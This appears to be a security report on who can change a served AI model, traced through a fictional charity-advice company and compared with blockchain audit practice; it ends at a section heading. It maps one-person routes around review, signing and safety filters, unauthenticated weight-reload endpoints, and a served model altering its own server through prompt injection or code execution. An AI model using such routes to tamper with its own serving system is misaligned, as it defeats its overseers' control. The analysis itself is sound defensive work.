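# Who is trusted with administrator keys to AI models: serving systems, weight updates and the controls on them

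## What an administrator key can change in an AI service

An administrator key is a credential that lets its holder change what an AI service runs, or who may change it, which ordinary users cannot do. It may be a cryptographic signing key, an access token, a role in a cloud account or a plain login. Any company that offers an AI model over the internet has such keys, because somebody has to install new versions and repair broken ones. Customers often cannot tell when a holder has changed something, because they only send text to a named model and get text back, and the name can stay the same even when the whole system behind it changes.

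Designers of AI services can trust the people who hold administrator keys and say so openly, require several people to approve each change, require a public waiting period before a change takes effect, or use hardware that keeps even the operator out. Much of the experience with joint approval and waiting periods comes from blockchain systems, where similar keys control money. Comparing these approaches requires knowing what a key holder can change and by which routes.

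### The path of a weight update

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The American research organisation RAND calls them "learnable parameters" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and puts the storage for a frontier model in the terabytes. The weights do nothing until a serving system, the machines and software that answer requests, loads them. A weight update replaces or alters the numbers that this system loads.

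The example from here on is an invented company, Fennick. It sells an advice assistant to housing charities. It took a model whose weights anyone can download, trained it further on tenancy law, and runs it on graphics processors (GPUs) rented from a cloud provider. Its staff include two release engineers, a safety lead, a platform administrator who looks after machines and accounts, and the founder, who keeps the master login to the cloud account.

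A new version at Fennick starts as a checkpoint, a folder of files that the training run writes to rented storage. A release program computes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes) and signs the list of hashes. The model and its signature then go into a model registry, the catalogue that servers fetch versions from. A release engineer edits a configuration file to send one request in twenty to the new version, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. When a server starts, it downloads the files, checks the signature and copies the weights into GPU memory.

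OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, reached users. The company combined several training changes that it had tested separately. It ran automated evaluations, hands-on expert checks and safety tests on the result, tried it on a small number of users, and rolled it out to everyone on 24 and 25 April. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

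Signing is a more recent addition to the path. Google (2025), with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer, released the first stable version of a library for signing models, and recommends checking signatures at every handover: on upload to a registry, on selection for deployment, and before further training. A valid signature is evidence that the files have not changed since they were signed. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* (2025), an introduction to the same library, the command that verifies a model takes the expected signer's identity as an input, so whoever writes that command into the server's start-up script decides whose signature is accepted. The choice of signer matters all the more because, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the signature can sit in the registry beside the model, where a person with write access could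 replace both.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) described producing and deploying a model as almost identical to building and deploying ordinary software. That seems right for the steps so far, but it fits loading less well, because the numbers that run may not be the ones somebody signed. *RTP-LLM* (2026), on Alibaba's serving engine, describes conversion code that maps the blocks of numbers in a checkpoint to the engine's internal parameters, combining or transforming them where a model requires it. Anyone who can edit such code can alter the running model while the signed file stays valid. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the loaded weights stay in GPU memory for the whole life of the service, and normal operation only reads them. A check done only at start-up would therefore miss later changes by someone who can write to the machine.

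Some weight updates involve no file. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a trainer adjusts the weights according to their scores, and the machines producing the answers need the new weights at every step. *ModelLess* (2026) describes these weights as having "no home in storage", because the trainer pushes them straight into running engines. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one serving library used for both this kind of training and live customer traffic. Whether the customer-facing servers also accept weights pushed this way depends on their configuration, which an auditor cannot learn from the registry alone. Another training system, described in *Miles v0.1* (2026), has an optional check that the engines hold the weights the trainer sent. It first fills the engine's memory with random noise, so that any block the transfer missed still holds noise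 afterwards. The check runs only once, at the start of training, so it can catch a faulty transfer but not someone swapping the weights later.

### Five things to change

An administrator at Fennick can replace the model's weights outright, or make a lighter change by loading an adapter, a small set of extra weights that shifts the model's behaviour and leaves the original weights unchanged. vLLM, the open-source serving program that Fennick uses, can load an adapter into a running server on a single web request if the operator has switched the feature on. Its documentation warns against doing this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. llm-d's *LoRA Adapter Rollout*, a guide for operators of a serving platform, says that new adapters can be deployed "without altering the underlying base model". This is convenient, but it also means that a hash of the base weights will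 not reveal that an adapter has been loaded.

The Gateway API Inference Extension, an add-on for routing requests to models, lets an administrator map a public model name to a specific version, so customers would see no new name when the version changes. In the project's rollout guide, twenty test requests are split evenly between two adapters, and after one edit all twenty go to the newer one.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, is quicker to change than the weights. When the GPT-4o update turned out to flatter users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. It began restoring the old model on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Someone who wanted to do damage could change the system prompt just as quickly.

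Safety filters often run as separate programs. Anthropic's May 2025 post on activating its ASL-3 protections (a stricter tier of its safety rules) describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons information. The accompanying report puts these classifiers in a different category from the measures that protect the weights. An administrator can therefore switch off a filter without touching anything the weight controls cover. The fourth thing an administrator can change is the serving code, which controls which model gets the request, whether the filter runs, and what happens to the answer on its way back.

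The last item is the permission list, which records who may do what. Anyone who can edit it can also gain the other four powers. Suppose the platform administrator may edit the list but may do nothing else it governs. She can add a line that grants herself another action, then carry it out. This works for every action on the list, so permission to edit it amounts to permission to do all of them, with one extra step.

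Kubernetes, the software that Fennick uses to run programs across its machines, generally prevents a user from creating a role with more rights than she already has. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, last modified in January 2026, lists the ways around this rule. The "escalate" right removes the restriction, the "bind" right lets a user assign people to roles whose rights she does not hold, and the "impersonate" right lets her act as somebody else. Even the ordinary permission to start a program in one partition of the cluster gives her the access of any service account (an identity under which programs run) in that partition.

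The containment argument applies only to powers that the list governs. Fennick's list, for instance, does not govern the cloud provider's own staff. If editing the list requires a second person or a waiting period, so does gaining any power through that edit.

### What a trust assumption is, and how one fails

Fennick tells its charities that every answer comes from the version it tested. The full form of such a claim is "P holds provided that party A does not misuse its power and nobody else obtains A's key." Everything after "provided" is the trust assumption. If that assumption is wrong, P can be false even though every technical control works as designed. "Misuse" has to include any use that makes P false, whatever the motive, because otherwise P could be false even when the assumption holds. Google states such an assumption openly when it says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming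 that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

When several people can each act alone, P requires the condition to hold for every one of them. If there are five such people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of failing the condition (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent.

The first half of the condition, that A does not misuse its power, can fail in three ways. A malicious administrator wants the harm. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on hidden changes to AI systems, describes insiders as employees with legitimate access, and lists foreign recruitment, ideology and personal grievance as motives. Whether the term should also cover a cloud provider's staff is disputed. A coerced administrator does not want the harm but gives in to a threat, an order or pressure from above. The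 same report singles out executives, who may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" and can often override security controls. A mistaken administrator means well, as in the case of the GPT-4o update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the measurements looked good and the company relied on them.

The second half of the condition fails when someone else uses an administrator's key to impersonate her, without any action on her part. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented case in which foreign agents phish the credentials of several training engineers and use them to plan a poisoned model.

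Malicious administrators, stolen passwords, coercion and mistakes are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Background checks may catch malicious administrators but are useless against a stolen password. A login that resists phishing doesn't help an administrator whose family is being threatened. A mistaken administrator will usually stop if a colleague points out the error, while a coerced one may be glad that the system doesn't let her comply alone.

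### Theft and tampering

Security engineers class theft, which takes a copy of the weights out of the service, as a confidentiality problem. They class tampering, which changes what the service runs, as an integrity problem, and Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity gets too little attention. RAND's report gives some support to that complaint, since it covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights and mentions integrity as important but outside its scope.

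A good defence against theft of a model's weights can be nearly worthless against tampering. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold its weights, which works because weights are large. One model in NVIDIA's registry is listed at 131.43 gigabytes. If the outbound limit were one megabyte a second (an invented figure), a thief would need about 36 and a half hours to get that model out, with a fair chance that somebody would notice. The limit does not apply to incoming data such as a malicious system prompt, which might take up only four kilobytes. Anthropic also lists tighter change management and two-party authorisation for access to weights. These can help against tampering if they cover writing as well as reading.

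Signatures, by contrast, reveal an altered file but don't prevent theft, because a thief can copy the signature along with the weights. The thief can then run the model without supervision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards reside in the weights, and that a person who has the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute the result. For Fennick, a swapped model is a much greater danger than theft. Its base model is public, so a thief would gain only Fennick's extra training, whereas a swapped model would reach every charity the same afternoon.

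Banerjee and Aarne describe a swap in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They recommend signed checkpoints, periodic comparison of the served model with a reference hash, and approval by more than one person before deployment. They rank poisoned training data as a greater danger than swaps, and a hash check can't detect it because the model was already poisoned when it was signed.

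### A test for unilateral power

A power is unilateral if one person can use it without anybody else's agreement. You can find out whether a change is unilateral by working backwards from the thing that would change.

1. List every place where the change could enter, from GPU memory back to the training output.
2. For each place, list the credentials that allow writing there.
3. For each credential, ask who can issue it, reset it or borrow it, and add those people's credentials to the list.
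4. Repeat until nothing new turns up, then count the people that each complete path needs.

The number of people needed to make a change is the smallest number required by any path to it. If that number is one, one person can make the change alone. Someone who holds two credentials still counts as one person. A guard on one path therefore does not raise the number while another path that needs fewer people stays open.

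Fennick believes that a change of model takes two people. It keeps its rollout settings and its server start-up script in a repository on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. A rule on the main branch (the official copy) requires approval from someone other than the person who submitted the change, and a deployment program then installs whatever the main branch contains. The test gives this:

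| Path to a different model | Credentials needed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed change to the repository | A release engineer's and a reviewer's | 2 |
| Direct change to the repository | The platform administrator's GitHub login | 1 |
| New program in the production partition | The platform administrator's Kubernetes login | 1 |
| Adapter sent to a running server, if the feature is on | One server access token | 1 |
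| Reset of other people's access | The founder's cloud master login | 1 |

Fennick's platform administrator can push a new rollout setting directly to the repository without anyone's review, even though an auditor who opens the settings page will see the review rule switched on. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, such rules do not by default apply to people with administrator permissions on the repository, which she has. In the same push, she can edit the start-up script to make herself the expected signer, and the signature check will then pass her model.

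GitHub offers a setting that extends the rule to administrators, which blocks the direct push. But as in the permission-list argument, the administrator can still edit the rules, so she can turn the setting off, push, and turn it back on. This path requires two people only if no single person can change the rule, and even then the other three one-person paths in the table remain open.

The count is also only an upper limit, since there may be a path that nobody listed. In Kubernetes, for example, the "get" permission on a part of the system called nodes/proxy lets the holder run commands inside every program on the machines concerned and bypasses the audit log, although its name suggests read-only access.

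## Who holds administrator powers today

At Fennick, the platform administrator and the founder can each change the model alone. The cloud company owns the machines the model runs on, and other people control the serving software and the public repository that Fennick's base model came from. A list of administrator key holders therefore has to extend well beyond a company's employees and include some programs.

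### The developer's own staff

Infrastructure staff often have more power than their job titles suggest. A large model may need several machines, which vLLM can coordinate through Ray, a program that spreads work over a cluster. According to vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, anyone who can run code in the Ray cluster is trusted as much as the server's main process. In one multi-machine set-up, vLLM also copies the main process's environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, often including passwords) to every worker machine, except for a few machine-specific ones and any that the operator excludes by name. The guide's sample exclusion list contains tokens for a model repository, a cloud account and a registry. If Fennick used this set-up without such a list, an engineer hired only to repair worker machines could probably read the token that writes to the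 model registry.

Someone who can write to vLLM's cache folders may be able to change what the server does, because vLLM loads files from those folders without checking their integrity, and some of the file formats can run code. Few companies would think to list that person as an administrator.

Release engineers hold logins to the configuration repository and the model registry, and usually control the identity that signs new versions. Colleagues who read the repository's history can see most of what these engineers do, but customers see only what the company chooses to announce.

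Security staff run the login system, the password store and the logs. They can typically reset a release engineer's login and then use it, or silence the alert that the reset triggers. A security team hired to watch a company's administrators therefore holds administrator powers too. Fennick is too small for a security team, so its platform administrator manages the logs herself and receives any alerts about her own account.

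### Executives

Fennick's founder could use her master login to the cloud account without telling anyone. She also has authority over the people who hold the other credentials. In a larger company, the chief executive may have no production login but still be able to get a filter switched off by asking.

When someone orders a change, at least one other person knows about it and could refuse or object, whereas a change made with a master login leaves only a log entry. An audit that counts credentials will find the login but not the authority to give orders, appoint the next platform administrator or rewrite the policy on who approves releases. Outsiders normally learn of such an order only if the company publishes it or an employee talks.

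### Cloud companies

A cloud company's power depends on what the developer hands over. Fennick rents machines and installs its own software, so its cloud provider controls the hardware and the layer beneath Fennick's programs. Other developers hand over the model itself. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets customers use models from many developers through one interface, and its documentation describes who controls the copies of those models.

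According to AWS's *Data protection*, there is one "Model Deployment Account" for each model developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs all of these accounts, and developers have no access to them. After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies all of the developer's inference and training software into the account and deploys from there.

This arrangement takes power away from the developer's staff. A malicious release engineer at the developer could not swap a model already delivered to the account, but she could still tamper with the next delivery. The developer also has to go through AWS to make an urgent repair. A customer who uses the same model through both the developer's own service and Bedrock therefore depends on two different sets of administrators.

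AWS says it keeps developers out of the accounts to protect privacy, since without access they can't read customers' prompts or Bedrock's logs. For AWS's own staff, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for data security, with qualifications for particular models. One exception, described in AWS's *Data retention*, is that some developers make human review by Amazon a condition of access to their models, and AWS staff may then read inputs and outputs.

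All of this is about who can read data. Even if nobody at AWS reads prompts, somebody there might be able to replace the model's files, so a customer who cares about tampering needs a second promise about who can change those files. AWS also recommends that customers log activity in their own accounts. Such a log would show a customer's employee switching to another model, but it would not cover an account that belongs to the Bedrock team, whose members hold administrator power whether or not they count as insiders.

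### Operators of open-source serving software

SGLang and Triton (NVIDIA's server) are free serving programs like vLLM. All three can change what they serve without a restart. Staff do this through endpoints, addresses on the server that trigger an action when a program sends them a request. The protection on these endpoints varies a good deal:

| Program and route | State as shipped | Credential once it is on |
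|---|---|---|
| vLLM, new weights over the web interface | Off; needs development mode | None |
| vLLM, new adapter | Off; needs two settings | The ordinary API key, if the operator has set one |
| vLLM, control service on a second port | Off; needs a port setting | None |
| SGLang, new weights or adapter | Refuses all requests until an admin key exists | The admin key |
| SGLang-Omni (a related project), new weights | Open | None, unless the operator sets an admin key |
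| Triton, loading a model | Off in the mode that older documentation gives as the default | Whatever the operator's gateway checks |

vLLM's documentation does not quite agree with itself about the first row. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* makes development mode a condition for using these endpoints, as does a post by vLLM (2026) on its tools for reinforcement learning. The security guide puts the endpoint that updates weights on a list of those that need no key even when the operator has set one, and leaves out the condition. Both can be true if the endpoint doesn't exist outside development mode and has no lock inside it. That is probably the right reading, because the two pages written about this feature agree with each other.

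vLLM's developers tell operators never to use development mode in production. But a company that trains a model and serves customers from the same machines would want these endpoints for the training. It could put a proxy in front of the server, a program that passes on only the requests on an approved list, and the guide recommends one. The power to replace the model then belongs to anyone who can edit the proxy's list, and to anyone already on the network behind it.

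To update the weights, a program acting as the trainer opens a channel to the server, announces an update, sends the weights in one or more batches, and closes the update. According to vLLM, the trainer needs only the published protocol, not a copy of vLLM. The developers also offer a test tool that pushes a saved model into a running server and compares its answers before and after. They built it to check that updates work for a new model, but it also means that someone who reaches the endpoint can use the endpoint without being an expert.

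Colleagues can't rely on the version label that a vLLM server reports to notice a swap of the weights. A separate request changes the label and leaves the weights alone. The label is also optional when an update finishes, so the weights can change while the label stays the same. Health checks don't help much either. If an update fails halfway, the server is left with a partly reloaded model but still passes its health check.

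The endpoint that loads adapters has a different weakness. It requires the API key if the operator has set one, but programs use the same key to ask the model ordinary questions. If Fennick turns adapter loading on, the website that passes on the charities' questions can load an adapter, and so can every developer who can read the key in the website's settings, even though nobody decided to make them administrators. vLLM's guide advises operators to limit these endpoints to trusted administrators by other means, such as a proxy.

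Sometimes network access gives someone the same powers as an administrator key. When vLLM spreads work across processors, it relies on PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, whose internal channels carry unencrypted messages and accept connections from anywhere. The guide recommends a firewall and an isolated network. Whoever writes the firewall rules then decides who can reach those channels, so that person also holds administrator powers.

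An SGLang server rejects requests to replace its weights unless the operator has set an admin key and the request includes it. The ordinary API key does not work. The same rule applies to loading and unloading adapters. The replacement model must have the same architecture and number of parameters as the current one, but this is a weak restriction because a maliciously retrained copy of the same model meets it.

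The strict rule may be recent. SGLang's list of launch options describes the admin key as required "when this is set", a weaker condition. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note on six flaws in SGLang and reported that most could be exploited without a login. One let anyone who could reach an adapter-loading endpoint run commands on the server. Another let an outsider copy all the weights if the operator had set no keys. A third exposed API keys on the server's information page if the operator had set only an admin key. CERT/CC had failed to reach an arrangement with the maintainers, and no patch existed at that date.

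An operator therefore can't rely on the documentation alone and should test whether its own server refuses an update request sent without a key. The result may differ even between related projects. According to SGLang's *RL Admin Control*, SGLang-Omni leaves its admin endpoints open by default "for backward compatibility", including those that replace weights.

In Triton, who can change the live model depends on the server's mode. NVIDIA's *Model Management* explains that in NONE mode the server loads the models in its folder at startup, ignores later changes to the folder and answers requests to load a model with an error. An older edition of the guide lists this mode as the default. In EXPLICIT mode an administrator loads models by request, and in POLL mode the server checks the folder at intervals and loads any changes. Anyone with permission to write to the folder can therefore change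 the live model under POLL, and can also do so under NONE once the server restarts, which may be soon on a busy cluster. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* advises operators to limit access to both the folder and the loading requests to trusted parties.

### Owners of accounts on model repositories

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish model weights for others to download. Account holders can create a write token, a string of characters that lets a program upload new files to the account's repositories. Anyone with the token has some power over every server that downloads those files, though the token holder and the server's operator may not know of each other.

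The extent of this power depends on how the start-up command identifies the model. SGLang accepts the name of a Hugging Face repository in place of a local folder. If the operator names no revision, SGLang uses the repository's default version, which is normally the latest upload. A server that fetches its model this way can restart with different weights even though nobody at the operator has changed anything. The operator can prevent this by naming a commit, the identifier of one exact upload, but not by naming a branch, because the repository's owner can add new uploads to a branch.

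SGLang can also compare the model's files with a list of checksums. The check is off by default, and if the operator turns it on without saying where the list is, SGLang uses the repository itself as the reference. This would catch a damaged download but probably not a replacement by somebody with a write token, because the reference would change along with the files.

The holder of a write token can use a malicious upload to take control of the serving code as well as the model. One flaw in the CERT/CC note allows this because SGLang would run commands contained in an older format of weights file while loading it. It is also possible if an operator lets a repository supply its own model code, an option that SGLang leaves off by default.

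Fennick is partly safe from this by accident, because it works from a copy it downloaded once. A later upload reaches its charities only if Fennick starts again from a fresh download. Outsiders can see more here than with most other holders because a public repository shows its upload history, but they can't see which servers have fetched which upload.

### Governing groups of blockchain-based networks

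Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in its own currency for running AI models and other computing services. Its many subnets each have their own rules for scoring the work. The program that defines the rules of the whole chain is stored on the chain, and an account with superuser rights can replace it in a single transaction. In 2025, a three-member group known as the triumvirate held those rights through a multisig, an account that needs the approval of several key holders. Plans to replace this arrangement were already under discussion, so the holders may have changed since. Anyone can look up the current superuser account on the chain.

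The triumvirate had a lot of power, but of a different kind from the platform administrator's at Fennick. By replacing the chain's program, it could change who got paid, who could join and what the balances were. This would not change the weights on a participant's own machine, though it could indirectly influence which weights participants ran, since they tend to run whatever earns money.

Each subnet's owner also publishes the scoring software that participants install on their machines. If participants have set their machines to fetch new versions automatically, anyone with write access to the owner's code repository can upgrade the software on those machines without the multisig's approval.

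An upgrade of the Bittensor chain is a public transaction, so anyone can see that it happened and when. It is harder to see what the upgrade does, because the transaction contains compiled code. To check it, an outsider has to rebuild the program from its published source and compare the result. Still, Bittensor users can learn that the rules have changed, while a charity that uses Fennick has no comparable way to learn that the model has changed.

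### Automated agents

Some administrator keys are held by programs. Fennick's deployment program has a credential that lets it start software on the production machines. The program exercises no judgement, so in practice its power belongs to whoever can change the repository's main branch.

AI agents make it harder to trace who made a change. Suppose a release engineer gives a coding agent her GitHub token to tidy up the rollout settings. If the agent misreads a web page and edits the wrong line, GitHub will record the change under her name, although no engineer chose to make it. Some companies also use AI systems to review changes, which can make it unclear who approved them.

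A served model can acquire administrator powers without anybody intending it. vLLM includes a demonstration tool that lets a model write Python code and run it in a container, a partly sealed-off environment on the same machine. The tool is off by default, and its container has no network isolation unless the operator adds it. The guide warns that the code may reach internal services. The code may also reach the address where a cloud machine collects its temporary credentials.

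If the operator has also left development mode on, the server exposes an endpoint that runs arbitrary methods on the serving engine, again without a key. Code written by the model could then alter the server that the model runs on. A customer could do the same through prompt injection, which means getting the model to follow instructions hidden in a document. This would take two poor decisions by the operator, and vLLM's developers warn in capital letters against leaving development mode on. But Fennick's permission list would not show that the model, or a customer steering it, had gained administrator powers.

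### Governments

A government usually has no login to an AI service, but it can order the people who do have logins to use them. Export controls, the rules on what a company may sell or transfer abroad, are one legal route. In June 2026 an AI company's models went offline for about 18 days after a US export-control order.

An order of this kind can go to the developer or to the cloud company that hosts the model, and either can stop the service by complying. A developer in one country that rents machines from a company in another may therefore answer to two governments. Splitting the keys among more employees does little to reduce this exposure if they are all subject to the same laws.

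The 18-day outage in June is evidence that an order can remove a model from use. It is weaker evidence about whether governments can have a model secretly altered, since an alteration needs more cooperation from staff and more of them have to keep quiet. Every customer notices an outage that long, but an order to loosen a filter or change a system prompt, with a ban on discussing it, would look from outside like any other quiet update.

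The table sets out the holders by what each can change and what an outsider could see:

| Holder | Power | Credential | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure staff | Weights, serving code, often the permission list | Cluster and cloud logins, write access to shared folders | None |
| Release staff | Model version, system prompt | Repository login, signing identity | Only what the company announces |
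| Security staff | Other people's access, alerts and logs | Administrator role in the login system | None |
| Executives | Any of the above, directly or by order | Master login, or authority over those who hold one | None, unless the company or an employee discloses it |
| Cloud company (Bedrock) | The hosted copy of the model and its software | Internal access to the deployment accounts | Only what AWS discloses |
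| Operator of an open-source server | Weights and adapters at run time | Admin key, ordinary API key or a place on the network | At most a version label that the operator can edit |
| Owner of a repository account | Files that other people's servers fetch | Write token | Public upload history, but not who loaded what |
| Bittensor's upgrade group | Rules of the chain | Multisig with superuser rights (2025) | Public transaction containing compiled code |
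| Automated agent | Whatever its credential allows | Service account or a borrowed token | None |
| Government | Shutdown, possibly alteration | Legal order to another holder | An outage is obvious, a secret change is not |

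## The case for trusting administrators and saying so

Fennick could spend the next year taking power away from its platform administrator and its founder. Or it could leave both with their keys, tell its charities that either of them can change everything, and let the charities decide whether to accept that. There is a serious argument for the second option, though it can look like an excuse for doing nothing. Many audits and research papers rely on that argument without stating it.

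### Somebody has to hold the keys

Somebody can change any control placed on an administrator, including Fennick's review rule. If Fennick moves its model onto hardware that keeps its own staff out, it has to trust the manufacturer, and manufacturers don't promise protection against some physical attacks. A system that nobody could alter would remove the need to trust administrators, but nobody could repair it. OpenAI, for example, needed staff who could quickly withdraw the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A company that tells its users they needn't trust anyone has probably overlooked somebody who can change the system.

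Auditors also have practical reasons to trust the owner. If "the owner could replace this program with a malicious one" counted as a severe flaw, every program with an owner would have it, and the finding would not help readers tell which programs are badly written. Auditors also have a fixed time to examine a fixed amount of code. Assuming the owner is honest lets them spend that time on flaws that strangers could exploit, which the owner usually wants to fix.

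Contracts and law give the assumption some backing. Unlike an anonymous attacker, an administrator is a known person who can be dismissed and sued. Suppose she could earn £50,000 by swapping a model but would lose £500,000 in pay, damages and reputation if someone found out (invented figures). Even an entirely selfish administrator should hold back if she thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. At Fennick, where the platform administrator keeps the logs herself, the chance may be well below that. Penalties also mainly deter malice, and do less to prevent mistakes, coercion or stolen keys.

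A defender of the position can concede all this. They need only argue that people can decide how much to rely on the service when they know whom they are trusting, but not when they have been told that "nobody can tamper with it".

### How smart-contract auditors grade an owner's power

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and moves it according to its code. Many have an owner account with special rights, such as changing fees, pausing withdrawals or replacing the program. Auditors therefore need a convention for grading powers that are dangerous even though they work as intended.

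In *Trust Assumptions in Smart Contract Audits*, an article for the audit firm Zealynx, Carlos (2026) sorts the holders of such powers into two categories. The design relies on fully trusted parties, such as a large group that must approve changes jointly, to act in good faith. Semi-trusted parties, such as a single administrator or a supplier of price data, have specific powers, but the auditor presumes that they may be malicious or have had their keys stolen. The auditor first grades a flaw by its impact and likelihood. If only a fully trusted party could exploit it, the auditor lowers the grade by one step, say from critical to high, and must note the reduction in the report. The grade stays the same if a semi-trusted party could exploit the flaw.

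Carlos writes that full trust is "earned, not declared". He asks for enough joint approvers that collusion is implausible, publicly known and reputable key holders, no one entity with several keys, and either a community veto or a timelock (a forced wait between announcing a change and carrying it out). He considers an administrator with a single key only semi-trusted, even with a seven-day timelock. Fennick's founder is also semi-trusted by this test, so if an auditor found that she could swap the model on her own, the auditor would report it at full severity.

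In Carlos's own example, an administrator can redirect a contract to false prices and drain it. He grades this risk critical if one key is enough, and medium if five of nine key holders must agree and then wait seven days. The grade drops two steps, although his rule allows only one. The second step may come from the likelihood score, since five people are harder to corrupt than one, but then he has counted the same fact twice.

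Carlos attributes this pattern to several leading audit firms. Contest platforms trust administrators more readily. Sherlock and Code4rena run public contests in which independent researchers compete for prizes by finding flaws in a client's code. Under Sherlock's *Criteria for Issue Validity*, as they stood in August 2026, judges trust a project's own roles unless the client declares a role untrusted in the contest's description or users can obtain it without the owner's permission, for instance by paying a fee. A single key that Carlos would call semi-trusted therefore counts as trusted on Sherlock if the client says nothing about it. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity* sets a similar default for bug bounties, which are standing offers of payment for reporting flaws.

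A client can narrow this trust by stating limits on what an administrator may do. If the client writes that the administrator can call a function only once, but the code allows two calls, the mismatch is a valid medium-severity finding. Clients once had to label their administrators as either trusted or restricted. The trusted label ruled out reports that administrators could steal funds, while the restricted label required a list of what they were allowed to do. Sherlock's *Criteria Changelog* records a change to this labeling rule in June 2024.

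Sherlock is more willing to consider administrators' mistakes than their malice. A researcher earns nothing for reporting that an administrator could set a fee above 100 per cent, because any administrator would see that this is wrong. But if a reasonable-looking fee of 20 per cent would stop the contract from recovering bad loans under certain conditions, the finding can be rated medium severity, since the administrator would not know the fee had that effect.

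Code4rena's *Severity classifications* start from the same expectation that all roles are trustworthy. Judges reject reports of reckless mistakes by administrators because they assume people preview their actions. Researchers put direct misuse of privileges in a "QA report", along with minor flaws. A privileged function that causes harm when someone uses it on reasonable assumptions can still be rated medium severity. The bug bounty edition reserves "high likelihood" for attacks that need no privileged access. Neither company gives a specific rule for stolen administrator keys, although a thief has every power that administrators are trusted not to abuse.

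These rules also give researchers little reason to spend a day working out an owner's powers. Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, in a version from 2024, set aside a fixed 4 per cent of the prize pool for all QA reports together. With a hypothetical pool of $100,000, every researcher who described the owner's powers would have shared $4,000 with everyone who reported a minor bug.

### Who gave the rating

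CodeHawks, a third contest platform, publishes submissions with a severity label at the top. *Centralization Risk and Single Points of Failure* (2025) and *Centralisation risk for trusted owners* are labelled "medium", and *Centralization Risk for Trusted Owners*, from a beginners' contest, is labelled "low". All three labels came from the submitters, not from judges. Judges rejected two of the findings, and the page for the third shows no ruling.

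The audit firm Zellic itself rates centralization risk. Its *Centralization risks* is part of an assessment of InfiniCard Vault, a contract that holds tokens. Another page, also titled *Centralization risks*, covers exchange contracts on the Ethereum and Blast blockchains. A third, *Centralization risk*, covers SAX, where a privileged account sets the scores that determine token prices.

| Contract or contest | What a privileged account can do | Rating | Who decided |
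|---|---|---|---|
| Core Contracts (CodeHawks) | Change parameters, pause contracts and sometimes withdraw funds, across 14 listed contracts | Medium, then invalid for "Non-acceptable severity" | Submitter, then lead judge |
| Beginners' contest (CodeHawks) | Carry out critical operations alone | Low, then invalid as "Design choice" | Submitter, then lead judge |
| Contest with a 20,000 USDC prize (CodeHawks) | Use critical functions with one key | Medium | Submitter only |
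| InfiniCard Vault (Zellic) | Withdraw approved tokens | Informational, low likelihood | Auditor |
| Exchanges on Ethereum and Blast (Zellic) | Withdraw all assets | None, a discussion note | Auditor |
| SAX (Zellic) | Drain the contract's liquidity | None, a discussion note | Auditor |

No judge or auditor in the table rated an owner's power above informational. These ratings reflect whether the code departs from its design, so they are a poor guide to how much users could lose, and a design that lets one account take everything can get a clean result. Anyone who stole the SAX key, for example, could set a token's score to zero, buy large amounts for nothing, raise the score and sell.

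Zellic warned in *Missing sanity checks for crucial protocol parameters* that administrators who turned malicious or lost their keys could set arbitrary values and cost investors their funds. The danger is much the same as in the discussion notes, but here the programmers could have added an obvious limit, a range check, and the report treats its absence as the problem.

Zellic usually advises telling users who holds the power and considering joint approval. For a contract called Cega, Zellic's *Centralization risks* reported that most of the trust rested on one role without a multisig, and called for clear disclosure to investors. This works tolerably well on a blockchain, where a careful investor can often read the code and look up which account owns it. Fennick's charities can't check for themselves in this way. A convention of disclosing the owner's power in a note at the back therefore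 harms the charities more than the investors, because the note may be all the charities get.

### Trusted owners in AI papers

Papers on AI security draw the same boundary in their threat model, the section that sets out what an attacker can do. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scrambles a model so that only users with a key get correct answers. It calls the model's owner "a fully trusted party", because the owner has the strongest incentive to protect the model. That assumption is harmless when the aim is to protect owners from thieves and unauthorised users, as it is here. The same argument would be poor if the concern were tampering, because an owner could save money by quietly serving a cheaper model, and a release engineer who holds the owner's key doesn't necessarily share the owner's incentives.

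Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, give a model private components that should run only for authorised requests. In 96 test events where the system should have denied access, none of the private components ran. Their attacker can write any prompt but "cannot modify the trusted policy object, model weights, inference binary, or host", and they say plainly that their guarantee depends on these parts being sound. An administrator at Fennick can change much the same parts, so an engineer there could tell at once that the method might stop a curious customer but would not stop the platform administrator.

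The boundary is harder to find in *KYA* (Quadri, 2026), which describes software for recording what AI agents do. Each record carries a checksum that depends on the previous record and on a secret key, so a later change to any record should be detectable. *KYA* lists a compromised operator who rewrites old records among the threats and claims full coverage of it, but also assumes "a trusted operator holding" the secret key. An operator with the key can change a record and recompute every checksum after it. The two statements are consistent if the compromised operator can write to the database but doesn't have the key. Someone who read only the coverage table would probably think the protection was stronger than that.

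### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

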